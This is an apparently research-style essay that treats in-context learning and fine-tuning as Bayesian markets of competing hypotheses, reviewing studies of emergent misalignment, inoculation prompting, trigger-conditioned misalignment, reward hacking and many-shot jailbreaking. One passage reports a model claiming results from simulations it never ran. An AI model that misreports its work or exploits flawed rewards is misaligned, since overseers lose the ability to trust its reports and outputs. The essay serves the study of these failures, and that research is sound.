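Whether a component won depends on which components we count. In the main network that He and colleagues studied, one frequency dominates each neuron, yet all 11 frequencies survive across its 512 neurons. Sager and colleagues' two networks use the same method, but one spreads it over 154 effective neurons and the other over 254. The two networks therefore had the same outcome if we treat methods as the traders, but very different outcomes if we treat neurons as the traders.

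In the market of Storkey and colleagues, splitting a trader into two identical halves changed nothing, and we can test whether the same is true of the parts of a network. It is true of Pinson's neurons, because two neurons of half the size together grow as fast as the original. In the equations of He and colleagues, splitting a frequency's contribution equally between two neurons makes it grow about 21% more slowly. In a simple model of equalised gradients, every unit grows by the same amount, so two halves together grow twice as fast as one whole. In these last two cases, a prediction about which parts gain influence depends on how we divide up the network.

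A circuit fits the definition of a hypothesis best because it makes its own predictions, whereas a frequency in Ding and colleagues' embedding produces a prediction only after later layers process it. But circuits are the hardest of these units to measure. Varma and colleagues measured how much weight each circuit needs by using networks that contained only that circuit. In a network that contains both, the circuits may share neurons and weights, so it isn't clear how much of their combined strength belongs to each.

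## A language model updating on its prompt

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Training sets the model's weights, and they stay fixed when people use it. Examples in the prompt can still change its predictions, which researchers call in-context learning. If a prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then breaks off at "Marie Curie was", a capable model will continue with "Polish" rather than "a physicist".

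Gradient descent is hard to read as a market because it changes the hypotheses as well as their shares. But a language model's weights don't change while it processes a prompt, so the model could hold a fixed set of hypotheses about the task and shift influence among them with each example.

### Averaging over possible tasks

The idea that models do this comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that each training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which makes some continuations likelier than others. A model that has learned the training distribution exactly must then give each output the probability

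Σ p(output | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt),

where the sum runs over every task that could lie behind the prompt. The second factor follows Bayes' rule, so by the identity with Kelly betting, the model's outputs are the prices of a betting market. The tasks are the traders, their posterior probabilities are their wealth, and they trade contracts on the next token.

Suppose a "nationality" task gives "Polish" a probability of 0.8 and an "occupation" task gives it 0.01. With equal weights, the model's probability is 0.41. If the examples about Einstein and Gandhi raise the weight of the nationality task to 0.99, the model's probability rises to 0.79.

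Prompts differ from training documents, which complicates the theory. A biography goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, whereas the prompt jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Such jumps are unlikely under every task and may by chance favour a wrong one. Xie and colleagues proved that the right task still becomes the most probable if each example provides more evidence for it, measured by KL divergence, than the jumps can provide against it. With enough examples, the model's most likely answer is then correct. Longer examples help because inputs provide evidence about the task even without their answers.

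The proof also assumes that the right task is one of those behind the training data. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. Xie and colleagues tested the idea on a small artificial dataset with hidden concepts, where two kinds of network learned in context and became more accurate with more and longer examples. Larger networks also learned better in context than smaller ones with the same training loss. The theory can't explain this difference because it describes only the training data, not the network.

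### When a rare task takes over

If a model averages over tasks, we can predict how many examples it takes for a rare task's share to exceed one half. Suppose a task starts with a share of 0.01, or odds of 1 to 99, and each example is twice as likely under this task as under the alternatives. Each example then doubles the odds. After six examples the odds are 64 to 99, a share of 0.39, and after seven they are 128 to 99, a share of 0.56.

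In general, if each example multiplies the odds by r, the task reaches a share of one half after

N* = −ln(prior odds) / ln r

examples. The crossing point is therefore linear in the prior log-odds. In this example, halving the prior odds adds one example. The change also looks sudden, because the task's share rises from 7% after three examples to 91% after ten.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this prediction on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked the model whether it would say various statements, filled the prompt with up to 128 earlier answers that all fitted one persona, and measured the probability of an answer that fitted the persona. The five personas included psychopathy, narcissism and the view that life has no meaning.

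They also changed the model's starting point by activation steering. They subtracted the average activations for contrasting answers from the average activations for answers in the persona, then added a multiple m of the difference to the model's activations. Their formula for the log-odds of the persona after N examples is

a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

Here b is the prior log-odds, a is the effect of steering and γ scales the evidence. In market terms, steering gives a trader money before the first bet, while examples let it earn more.

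The formula predicted the model's behaviour well at steering strengths left out of the fit, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation for the crossing points was 0.97. As expected, the effects of steering and examples were additive in the log-odds.

However, the exponent 1 − α is below 1, so later examples count for less than earlier ones. The crossing point still depends on the prior, but it isn't linear in the log-odds. The table shows how much this could matter for an illustrative α = ½, if the first example doubles the odds in both cases.

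| Prior share | Examples needed if evidence grows with N | Examples needed if evidence grows with √N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 100 |

A market maker would behave roughly like this if its liquidity rose with the square root of the number of trades, as Frongillo and colleagues suggested.

Bayes' rule could also produce a slowdown, because "every other persona" is a group of traders. Suppose the target persona predicts each example with certainty, half of its rivals by weight give each example a probability of 0.5, and the other half give 0.9. The first example multiplies the target's odds by 1.43. After ten examples, the worse rivals have lost nearly all their weight, and the next example multiplies the odds by only 1.11. Fitting an exponent is therefore not enough to determine which explanation is right.

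The fit is also weaker evidence for Bayes' rule than it looks, because any system that adds two influences and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve would produce the same pattern. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated both the prior and the strength of the evidence from the behaviour that the formula was meant to explain. In a real market, the individual traders' forecasts determine how much each example counts, so a stricter test would measure those forecasts separately.

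The formula describes average behaviour better than individual answers, covers only two alternatives at a time, and fails if steering is too strong. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on some other models.

The tasks are fixed, so they can't manipulate one another, but whoever writes the prompt can choose the evidence. In many-shot jailbreaking, a user fills a prompt with examples of harmful answers until the model starts giving them too. The crossing point is an estimate of how many examples this takes.

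### Competing strategies

A model might have several ways of learning from a prompt, and each could itself be a Bayesian mixture. Park, Lubana and colleagues studied this in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) using Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. They created sets of 4 to 2,048 chains with ten states each and trained a small transformer to continue sequences from them.

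The transformer could memorise the chains, work out which ones best fitted the prompt, and predict from those. Or it could ignore the known chains and estimate the probabilities from the prompt alone. Either method could use the frequencies of single states or of pairs of neighbouring states, which makes four strategies. A weighted blend of the four matched the transformer's predictions with a KL divergence close to zero.

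The dominant strategy depended on the number of chains, the amount of training and the length of the prompt. With 128 chains, the transformer learned to predict unfamiliar chains after about 600 training steps. It got worse at predicting them with more training, as it came to rely on memorised chains.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict such changes. In one of their tasks, a transformer sees coloured balls drawn from one of D urns and predicts the next colour. The memorising strategy is a Bayesian mixture of the D urns. The generalising strategy adds one imaginary ball of each colour to those already drawn and uses the resulting proportions as probabilities. With eight colours, if three of the first four balls are red, it gives red a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 8), or one third.

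Their model treats training as a contest between these two strategies. After N training steps, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

γN^(1−α)ΔL − C.

ΔL is how much lower the memorising strategy's loss is on the training data, and C is a penalty for its greater complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. The generalising strategy leads at first because it is simpler, but the memorising strategy eventually overtakes it. Adding urns raises C and reduces ΔL, so this happens later.

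They fitted only three numbers per task, using part of the data from 11 training runs. Across three tasks, the predicted share of memorising correlated at 0.98 or higher with how closely the transformer's outputs matched that strategy. The formula also correctly predicted that the time to the changeover would grow faster than the number of urns, although the last two measured times strayed from the predicted curve.

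In grokking, the change goes the other way, from memorising to generalising, because weight decay repeatedly penalises the memorising circuit more. Here, the memorising strategy predicts better, and its complexity counts against it only once, like low starting wealth in a market. Its steady advantage in prediction eventually outweighs that single penalty, but would not outweigh a larger penalty applied at every step.

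Wurgaft and colleagues describe their model as a Bayesian mixture of the two strategies, but its weights depend on training and, unlike those in a market, stay the same throughout a prompt. In a full mixture, the prompt would change them too. If the balls came from an unfamiliar urn, and the memorising strategy gave each ball half the probability that the generalising one did, ten balls would cut the memorising strategy's odds by a factor of about 1,000. Their main analysis couldn't test whether transformers shift the weights this way, because it used only sequences from urns in the training set.

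Strategies can also help each other during training, whereas in a betting market one trader can gain only what others lose. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studied a task that a transformer could solve either from the context or from what its weights had stored. After long training, the transformer settled on a strategy that combined the two. In-context learning appeared temporarily before then, partly because the combined strategy that later displaced it had helped it form.

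Some tasks may be too rare to become traders. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes training data in which a large pool of rare tasks makes up a tenth of the total weight. With 1,000 rare tasks, each has a share of 0.0001. A network can't memorise so many rare tasks, so it has to learn a general method instead, and it has no separate hypothesis for each one. The crossing formula therefore doesn't apply to them, though it would predict that a rare task takes over after 14 examples if each example doubled the odds.

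### Tests of Bayesian consistency

We can also test for Bayesian averaging without knowing the hypotheses, by checking whether the current forecast equals the average of the possible next forecasts, weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities. The original rain forecaster gave rain a probability of 0.6. Its next forecast is 0.67 if it rains and 0.50 if it stays dry, so the average is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.50, which is 0.6 after rounding. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. If the average were higher than 0.6, the forecast would rise on average by the forecaster's own probabilities, so it should already have been higher.

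Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied this test to Llama 2, Mistral and several models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They showed each model a series of observations, such as 50 coin flips, and had it generate more. If the model is consistent, the average of its generated flips shouldn't drift as the series continues.

Most of the models passed the coin-flip test when they generated 25 more flips, but failures were more common when they generated 100. In a test with numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short descriptions of patients with and without a symptom. Some models' uncertainty also shrank more slowly than Bayes' rule requires as they saw more data. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

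The failures on long series are the weakest part of this evidence because, as Falck and colleagues note, small errors accumulate when a model continues from its own output. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each flip would go wrong at some point in 22% of series of 25 flips and 63% of series of 100. The other failures they report occurred on shorter series. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reduces sampling noise by reading the model's probabilities directly.

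The test also assumes that the order of the flips doesn't matter. A model trained on ordinary text might give some weight to the hypothesis that heads and tails alternate. Its forecast for the next flip would then differ from its forecast for the one after, even if it followed Bayes' rule perfectly. The results therefore rule out only mixtures of hypotheses that each treat the flips as independent. Any forecaster can count as a Bayesian with a single hypothesis, so calling a model Bayesian means little until someone specifies the hypotheses. Wurgaft and colleagues similarly argue that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions.

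*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025) finds that rearranging the same examples changes a transformer's predictions, and traces this to the way it encodes positions. The predictions are still closer to a Bayesian forecast than to the raw frequencies, especially when there are few examples. Averaging the predictions from different orders also reduces log loss. If one order gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives 0.5, their average log loss is 0.40, but the average forecast of 0.7 has a log loss of 0.36. *Position* (2026), which reviews results for and against Bayesian updating, suggests that departures from Bayes' rule can come from mixed training data and from the design of the prompt.

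Newer models can do much better if they can work through the problem before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave five models a prior over eight invented classes of protein, told them exactly how likely each experimental result was for each class, and asked for updated probabilities after each experiment. In a second task, the models played Twenty Questions about animals.

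When the models had to answer immediately, they strayed far from Bayes' rule after a few steps. By the end, they gave the right answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian did. The three models that could reason in text before answering were almost exactly right on the simpler protein problems. On harder ones, where no formula gives the answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. Once it could run code, it came close to the exact answer.

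Filbry and colleagues also asked models for the probabilities of related events. When they asked about each event in a separate conversation, more than half of the sets of answers were usually open to a Dutch book. Within a single conversation, the figure fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for another model.

This is good evidence that models can apply Bayes' rule, but little evidence about whether they contain a market, because the steps a model writes out needn't resemble the process that produces each token. The immediate answers test more directly for a built-in mixture, and those were poor. But they also required arithmetic with stated probabilities, which is different from continuing a familiar pattern.

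### Looking for the hypotheses inside the model

Most of this evidence comes from models' outputs. Xie and colleagues' formula would hold for any model that matched the training distribution, whether or not it represented tasks separately. To find a market inside a model, researchers would have to locate the hypotheses and their weights, then show that changing either changes the predictions.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* comes closest. It studies a small transformer trained on Markov chains like those of Park and colleagues. The study replaced the signals between parts of the network with their averages, one connection at a time, to see which connections each strategy needed. It found a different subcircuit for each of the four strategies.

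In the subcircuit that memorises chains using pairs of states, the first layer turns each pair into a vector and the second layer averages these vectors over the prompt. This average, called a task vector, indicates how probable each chain is. When the researchers inserted the task vector from one chain's sequence while the network was reading a sequence from another chain, the network predicted according to the first chain. The task vector therefore plays the role that wealth plays in the market.

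The network contains the posterior, but the individual chains, which are the traders in the market reading, share components instead of having their own. This is possible because a chain's log-likelihood is a sum over pairs of states, so one average over pairs can carry the evidence for all the chains. Later parts of the network turn that average into a prediction.

In the study's simplified account of how the subcircuits compete during training, the network shifts weight towards whichever currently predicts better, and the other then learns more slowly because it receives smaller gradients. A small early lead can therefore decide the outcome, even if the losing subcircuit would eventually have predicted better. The transformer memorised when there were fewer than about 94 chains and otherwise learned a general method first. Slowing the general subcircuit roughly doubled this threshold, and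 helping the network to memorise raised it tenfold.

Researchers have found representations of belief in large language models, but not yet a list of competing tasks. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six open language models with long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states and emits a letter at each step. An ideal predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state and updates these probabilities with every letter.

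A linear function of the models' activations explained 83% to 99% of the variation in these probabilities at the best layer. When Balcells and colleagues inserted activations for a different belief at the last ten letters, the models' predictions moved to match that belief. Inserting a random belief didn't have that effect. However, the next-letter probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so the intervention might have worked by changing those probabilities rather than the belief.

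These hypotheses concern the current state of one process. In-context learning also requires the model to work out which process it is seeing, but the experiment measured beliefs only after the models had read 15,000 letters, by which point they had largely identified the process. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) comes closer to that problem. It prompted a language model with numbers drawn from an unknown distribution and found that the model's representations of the mean and spread lay along smooth curved surfaces. If the model represents its beliefs about tasks in general on such a surface, neighbouring hypotheses blend into each other and cannot be treated as separate traders.

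## Fine-tuning as selection among behaviours

A prompt affects a language model only while the model processes it. Fine-tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, changes the model's weights and so affects every later conversation. In reinforcement learning, one form of fine-tuning, the model generates responses, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. If training also penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, the best possible result follows Bayes' rule exactly.

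### Reward as evidence

Without a penalty, the model with the highest expected reward would always give the single highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Developers usually prevent it by maximising

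E[r(y)] − β KL(π, π₀),

where r(y) is the reward for response y, π₀ is the original model, π is the fine-tuned one and β sets the cost of each unit of divergence. The maximum is at

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule with the original model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the strength of the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. The objective equals a constant, β ln Z, minus β times the divergence between π and this posterior, so it is largest when the two are the same.

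Suppose a model gives long answers 90% of the time and short ones 10% of the time. Short answers earn a reward of 1, long ones earn 0, and β is 0.5. The reward then counts as evidence of e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, in favour of short answers. Their share rises to 0.1 × 7.4 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 7.4), or 0.45. If β were 0.25, the evidence would be about 55 to 1 and the share would be 0.86.

In market terms, the responses are the traders and their probabilities are their wealth. The update is a single step of mirror descent with the KL divergence and a learning rate of 1/β. As with the regret bound, the optimum's expected reward minus the penalty falls short of any behaviour's reward by at most β ln(1/prior share). In the example, the shortfall is 0.75 and the limit is 1.15.

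However, the developer sets how much the reward counts as evidence by choosing β. Training for longer adds no evidence, because the optimum stays at 0.45. The share would rise to 0.86 only if the developer made the fine-tuned model the new reference point and trained again.

### Where training departs from the optimum

Training can reinforce only responses that the model produces. Suppose one response has a prior probability of one in a million, it alone earns a reward of 1, and β is 0.05. At the optimum it would have a share of 99.8%, but a run that samples 10,000 responses from the initial model has only a 1% chance of producing it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that, for this reason, many current models finish training without certain forms of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring rule. Even when a rare response appears, gradient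 descent on softmax shares increases its share much more slowly than Bayes' rule would.

The penalty may also matter less than the formula suggests. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the divergence reaches a chosen limit. A run that stops early won't necessarily end near the Bayesian posterior.

Korbak and colleagues also mention that expected reward rises roughly with the square root of the divergence during training, which their theory doesn't explain. The formula gives this relationship for the optima at different values of β if rewards under the original model follow a bell curve. But the intermediate stages of a training run need not be optima for any β.

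A more important limitation is that the formula treats each prompt separately. If rewards depend only on answers to coding questions, the optimum leaves answers to all other questions unchanged. To explain why training on code might change a model's advice about money, we need hypotheses that make predictions about many kinds of prompt.

### Selecting motives and characters

Two proposals supply such hypotheses. In Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model, the hypotheses are motives and other cognitive patterns. A pattern's influence depends on selection by training and on "implicit priors", meaning everything else that favours one pattern over another, such as imitation of human text or the simplicity of a motive.

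Suppose the intended motive has a prior share of 0.90 and earns an average reward of 0.8 because the scoring rule is flawed. A motive to seek reward has a share of 0.06, and a motive to gain long-term power has 0.04. Both earn 1 by exploiting the flaw. If the formula applies to motives and β is 0.1, the intended motive falls to 0.55. The other two rise to 0.27 and 0.18, still in a ratio of 3 to 2. The model therefore predicts that flawed rewards weaken the intended motive, but that the relative shares of equally successful alternatives depend only on their priors. The follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives.

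The second proposal is *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic. It starts from the fact that a model trained on human text learns to simulate many characters, or personas. The assistant that users talk to is one of them. Pre-training leaves open what this assistant is like, and fine-tuning provides evidence about it. In the paper's formal statement, training on a response y to an input x gives more weight to characters likely to respond to x with y, and less to the others. The result is still a distribution over characters, which the prompt can shift further.

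Under the behavioural selection model, we ask which motive would earn the reward, while under the persona selection model we ask what sort of character would give this response. For example, Marks and colleagues describe a model that was trained to use archaic names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, stating that the United States has 38 states. In another experiment, a model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Selection by reward can't explain this, because no German response received a reward.

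Marks and colleagues don't claim that characters explain everything an assistant does. They leave open whether the underlying network has goals of its own, and they attribute some strange errors to poor simulation. Attributing errors this way makes the theory harder to test, since one can explain an uncharacteristic answer as a failed attempt to play the character.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. This spread from narrow bad training data to broadly bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that, in the original experiment, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as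 were 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a security course.

The persona selection model explains both results by a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable two characters make the same response. These numbers are invented to show the calculation:

| | Careful character | Malicious character |
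|---|---|---|
| Prior share | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Probability of insecure code, not requested | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Probability of insecure code, requested | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share after one unrequested example | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Share after one requested example | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The malicious character is 50 times as likely as the other character to produce an unrequested example, and it would also give harmful answers about money or politics. Both are equally likely to produce a requested example, so training on one doesn't change their shares.

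This account predicts the direction of the effect correctly, but not its size. It gives the malicious character 96% of the weight after two unrequested examples, yet most answers were still acceptable after 6,000. One could add a narrow character that always writes insecure code but is otherwise careful. Even if its prior share were 10,000 times smaller than the malicious character's, it would overtake the malicious character after 14 examples, because each example doubles its relative odds. Exact Bayesian updating would then make the broad misalignment temporary. If the malicious character also wrote insecure code every time, the examples would not change the two characters' relative odds. Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real model, so the theory can't yet predict how often a model will misbehave.

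Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. It also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for incorrect answers. A reward is a number and carries much less information than a written example, so the researchers took this result as a sign that training draws on a representation the model already has. Some of the reasoning models described themselves as a "bad boy" or another unruly persona before answering.

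### Looking for the characters inside a model

Wang and colleagues searched for such representations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into separate features. One feature, which they called the toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model they examined. It also responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

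In a market with fixed total wealth, a gain for the toxic persona would require a loss elsewhere. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) found that training on bad advice weakens features linked to helpful answers. Restoring the most affected feature cut misalignment to below 1% in all the models tested. But suppressing many of the features that were best at restoring good behaviour did little to cause bad behaviour. If harmful and helpful characters simply exchanged influence, suppressing these features should have caused bad behaviour as effectively as strengthening them restored good behaviour.

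Nadaf provides stronger evidence that the representation exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf compared the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open language model, on identical text when a prompt described the speaker as reckless or as careful. The differences shared a small set of directions across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

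However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment didn't separate the two. In a different test, Nadaf couldn't reproduce the effect of a stated educational purpose. Models trained on unrequested insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and models trained on code requested for education did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The likelihood-ratio explanation predicts the opposite order. Nadaf's more sensitive measure, taken at the first training step, showed a small difference in the expected direction, but an ordinary chat dataset pushed the model towards misaligned answers more than insecure code did.

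Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that misalignment training strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open models. Fine-tuning on human-written documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on their content rewritten as instructions and responses did. This fits the persona selection model, because a harmful reply in the assistant's role is much stronger evidence about the assistant than a document in someone else's voice.

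### Asking for the behaviour during training

If a request can remove the evidence of malice, developers could add such a request deliberately. In inoculation prompting, they add to the training data an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave it out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this by training a model on answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Without it, the trained model used capitals but still answered in English.

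Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to counter emergent misalignment. It sharply reduced the spread of bad behaviour from three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each. An instruction describing subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention errors had no effect.

They also tested whether a meaningless instruction would work once the model had learned what it implied. They trained a model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct request for Spanish at preventing Spanish from spreading. "You are Alice" was much less effective against capitals, and they could not explain why.

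The formula for penalised reinforcement learning shows how this could work. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) treats the reward as a sum of scores for separate traits, including some that the developer didn't intend to reward. An inoculation prompt raises the probability of responses with the unwanted trait before training starts. If it raises that probability by as much as the unintended part of the reward would, training doesn't increase the trait any further. In our example, a prompt that raised the share of short answers from 0.10 to 0.45 would have the same effect as the whole reward.

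This predicts that prompts which elicit a trait more strongly will also inoculate better. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites an earlier study that found this correlation, and reports that its own prompts often failed to elicit the unwanted behaviour, perhaps because the original model refused. The best of ten rephrasings asked the model to play a villainous adviser. Bhalla and colleagues tested the wider theory by adding five traits, such as overconfidence, to 5% of a model's training examples. Inoculation and two other methods based on the same idea usually reduced the traits substantially, though by varying amounts.

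### Behaviour that returns with the right cue

These interventions can leave bad behaviour in place in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. But when a question about being bored on a road trip was changed to mention a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

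They found the same pattern after mixing insecure code with harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 25.0% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, and was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code.

A Bayesian can explain this with a character that is malicious only in coding contexts. Harmless conversations are evidence against a character that is malicious everywhere, but not against the conditional one. This also explains how Wang and colleagues could suppress misalignment with only 200 harmless examples after training on insecure code. The conditional character accounts for both kinds of data, so the harmless examples don't have to outweigh the insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that some misalignment remained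 after 10,000 harmless examples. It was rare, at 0.41% with the Python cue, but that was about ten times the rate without the cue.

Inoculation produced a result that is harder to explain. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of those answers. Inoculating it by training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten runs. Giving the model the same instruction after training brought the behaviour back almost every time. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought it back in a substantial share of cases, despite having the opposite meaning.

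A likelihood ratio based on what the instruction means would predict a decrease. The model may instead have learned to respond to the instruction's wording or general form. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this idea. Prompts bring the behaviour back more strongly when their activations are close to those of the inoculation prompt, and similarity between activations predicts this effect better than similarity between texts. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites a study that attributes part of inoculation's benefit to the presence of any fixed training prompt. That can't be the whole explanation, because the irrelevant instruction in Tan and colleagues' experiment had no effect.

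The results also vary a lot between training runs and prompts. After training on the Hitler data with a second inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known person from the twentieth century, the behaviour returned only when prompts used very similar wording. When GPT-4.1 was trained on false answers it had generated itself, opposite instructions no longer triggered misalignment, but the original inoculation prompt still did in 11.6% of answers, about half the rate after training on another model's answers.

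### Rival explanations

Emergent misalignment may not involve inferring a character. Tan and colleagues mention that models may generalise broadly because a general solution is more stable, meaning that small changes to the weights disturb it less. It may also be more efficient. A model that gives bad advice only about medicine must also recognise medical questions, so it may need larger weight changes than one that gives bad advice about everything. Efficiency played a similar role in grokking, where weight decay favoured the circuit that needed smaller weights.

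In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules to find a narrower solution, but no strong run behaved better in general while fitting the training data equally well. This is expected if narrow solutions are hard to reach, though other schedules might still find one. The fish recipes show that a model can learn a narrower rule when the data include counterexamples. Both theories predict this, because counterexamples are evidence against a generally malicious character and raise the loss of a general solution.

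The efficiency account can explain inoculation too. With the invented numbers in the table, the log loss on the first insecure example is 4.2 if the user didn't request it and 0.7 if the user did. Gradient descent has less loss to reduce in the second case, so it changes the weights less, whatever the example implies about its author. Tan and colleagues describe their results similarly, saying that inoculation makes the data less surprising.

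To separate surprise from evidence about character, we need examples that are surprising but harmless. Tan and colleagues trained a model to express odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became misaligned. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. It isn't obvious that malicious characters like bad recorder music much more often than kind ones do, so this result favours surprise as the explanation. But the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction also reduced the effect here, which suggests that the model associated odd tastes with malice. A clearer test would measure the probability the original model assigns to each answer coming from a malicious speaker and from a careful one, then check whether the ratio predicts how far the misalignment spreads.

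Nadaf tested another explanation, that misalignment is an accidental by-product of weight changes that serve the narrow task. If so, dividing a fixed amount of bad data among four subjects should weaken the effect. Dividing the data instead increased misalignment, by more than merging separately trained models could explain. This is evidence against the by-product explanation but not against the efficiency explanation, because one general rule replaces four narrow ones. A character's prior share may partly reflect efficiency, since the behavioural selection model includes simplicity among its implicit priors.

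*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training a model against its own beliefs can cause misalignment. The persona selection model could explain this by treating such training as evidence of a dishonest character, but it doesn't predict how coherent that character will be, as *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers have supported the competing theories with different models, data and training methods, so nobody has yet tested them against each other.

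Fine-tuning may also change the characters themselves. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) had models answer questionnaires as various characters and compared the answers. After harmful fine-tuning, the characters became cruder and less distinct. A Bayesian mixture can't produce this change because its hypotheses are fixed.

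## Hypotheses that misreport to gain weight

The earlier example with absolute error showed that an expert seeking weight may report something other than its belief. Whether misreporting helps the expert depends on the update rule and on what the expert is trying to maximise.

### Two misreports in the market of bettors

In the market of Kelly bettors, suppose one bettor holds a share w of the wealth, believes the event has probability p and bets as if the probability were r. Its rivals' reports average s, so the price is m = wr + (1 − w)s. The bettor's next share is wr/m if the event happens and w(1 − r)/(1 − m) if it doesn't.

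If w is tiny, the bettor's report has almost no effect on m. Its expected next share is

w[pr/m + (1 − p)(1 − r)/(1 − m)],

which is a straight line in r. The line slopes upwards if p is above m, so a bettor that wants the highest expected share should report 1, and if p is below m it should report 0. Suppose the price is 0.50 and the bettor believes 0.55. By reporting 1 it expects to multiply its share by 1.10, against 1.01 if it is honest, but it has a 45% chance of losing everything.

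A bettor that maximises the expected logarithm of its share avoids that risk. If it is tiny, it does best by being honest, which is the ordinary Kelly result. If it is large, its report moves the price. Setting the derivative of p ln(wr/m) + (1 − p) ln(w(1 − r)/(1 − m)) to zero gives

ps/(rm) = (1 − p)(1 − s)/((1 − r)(1 − m)).

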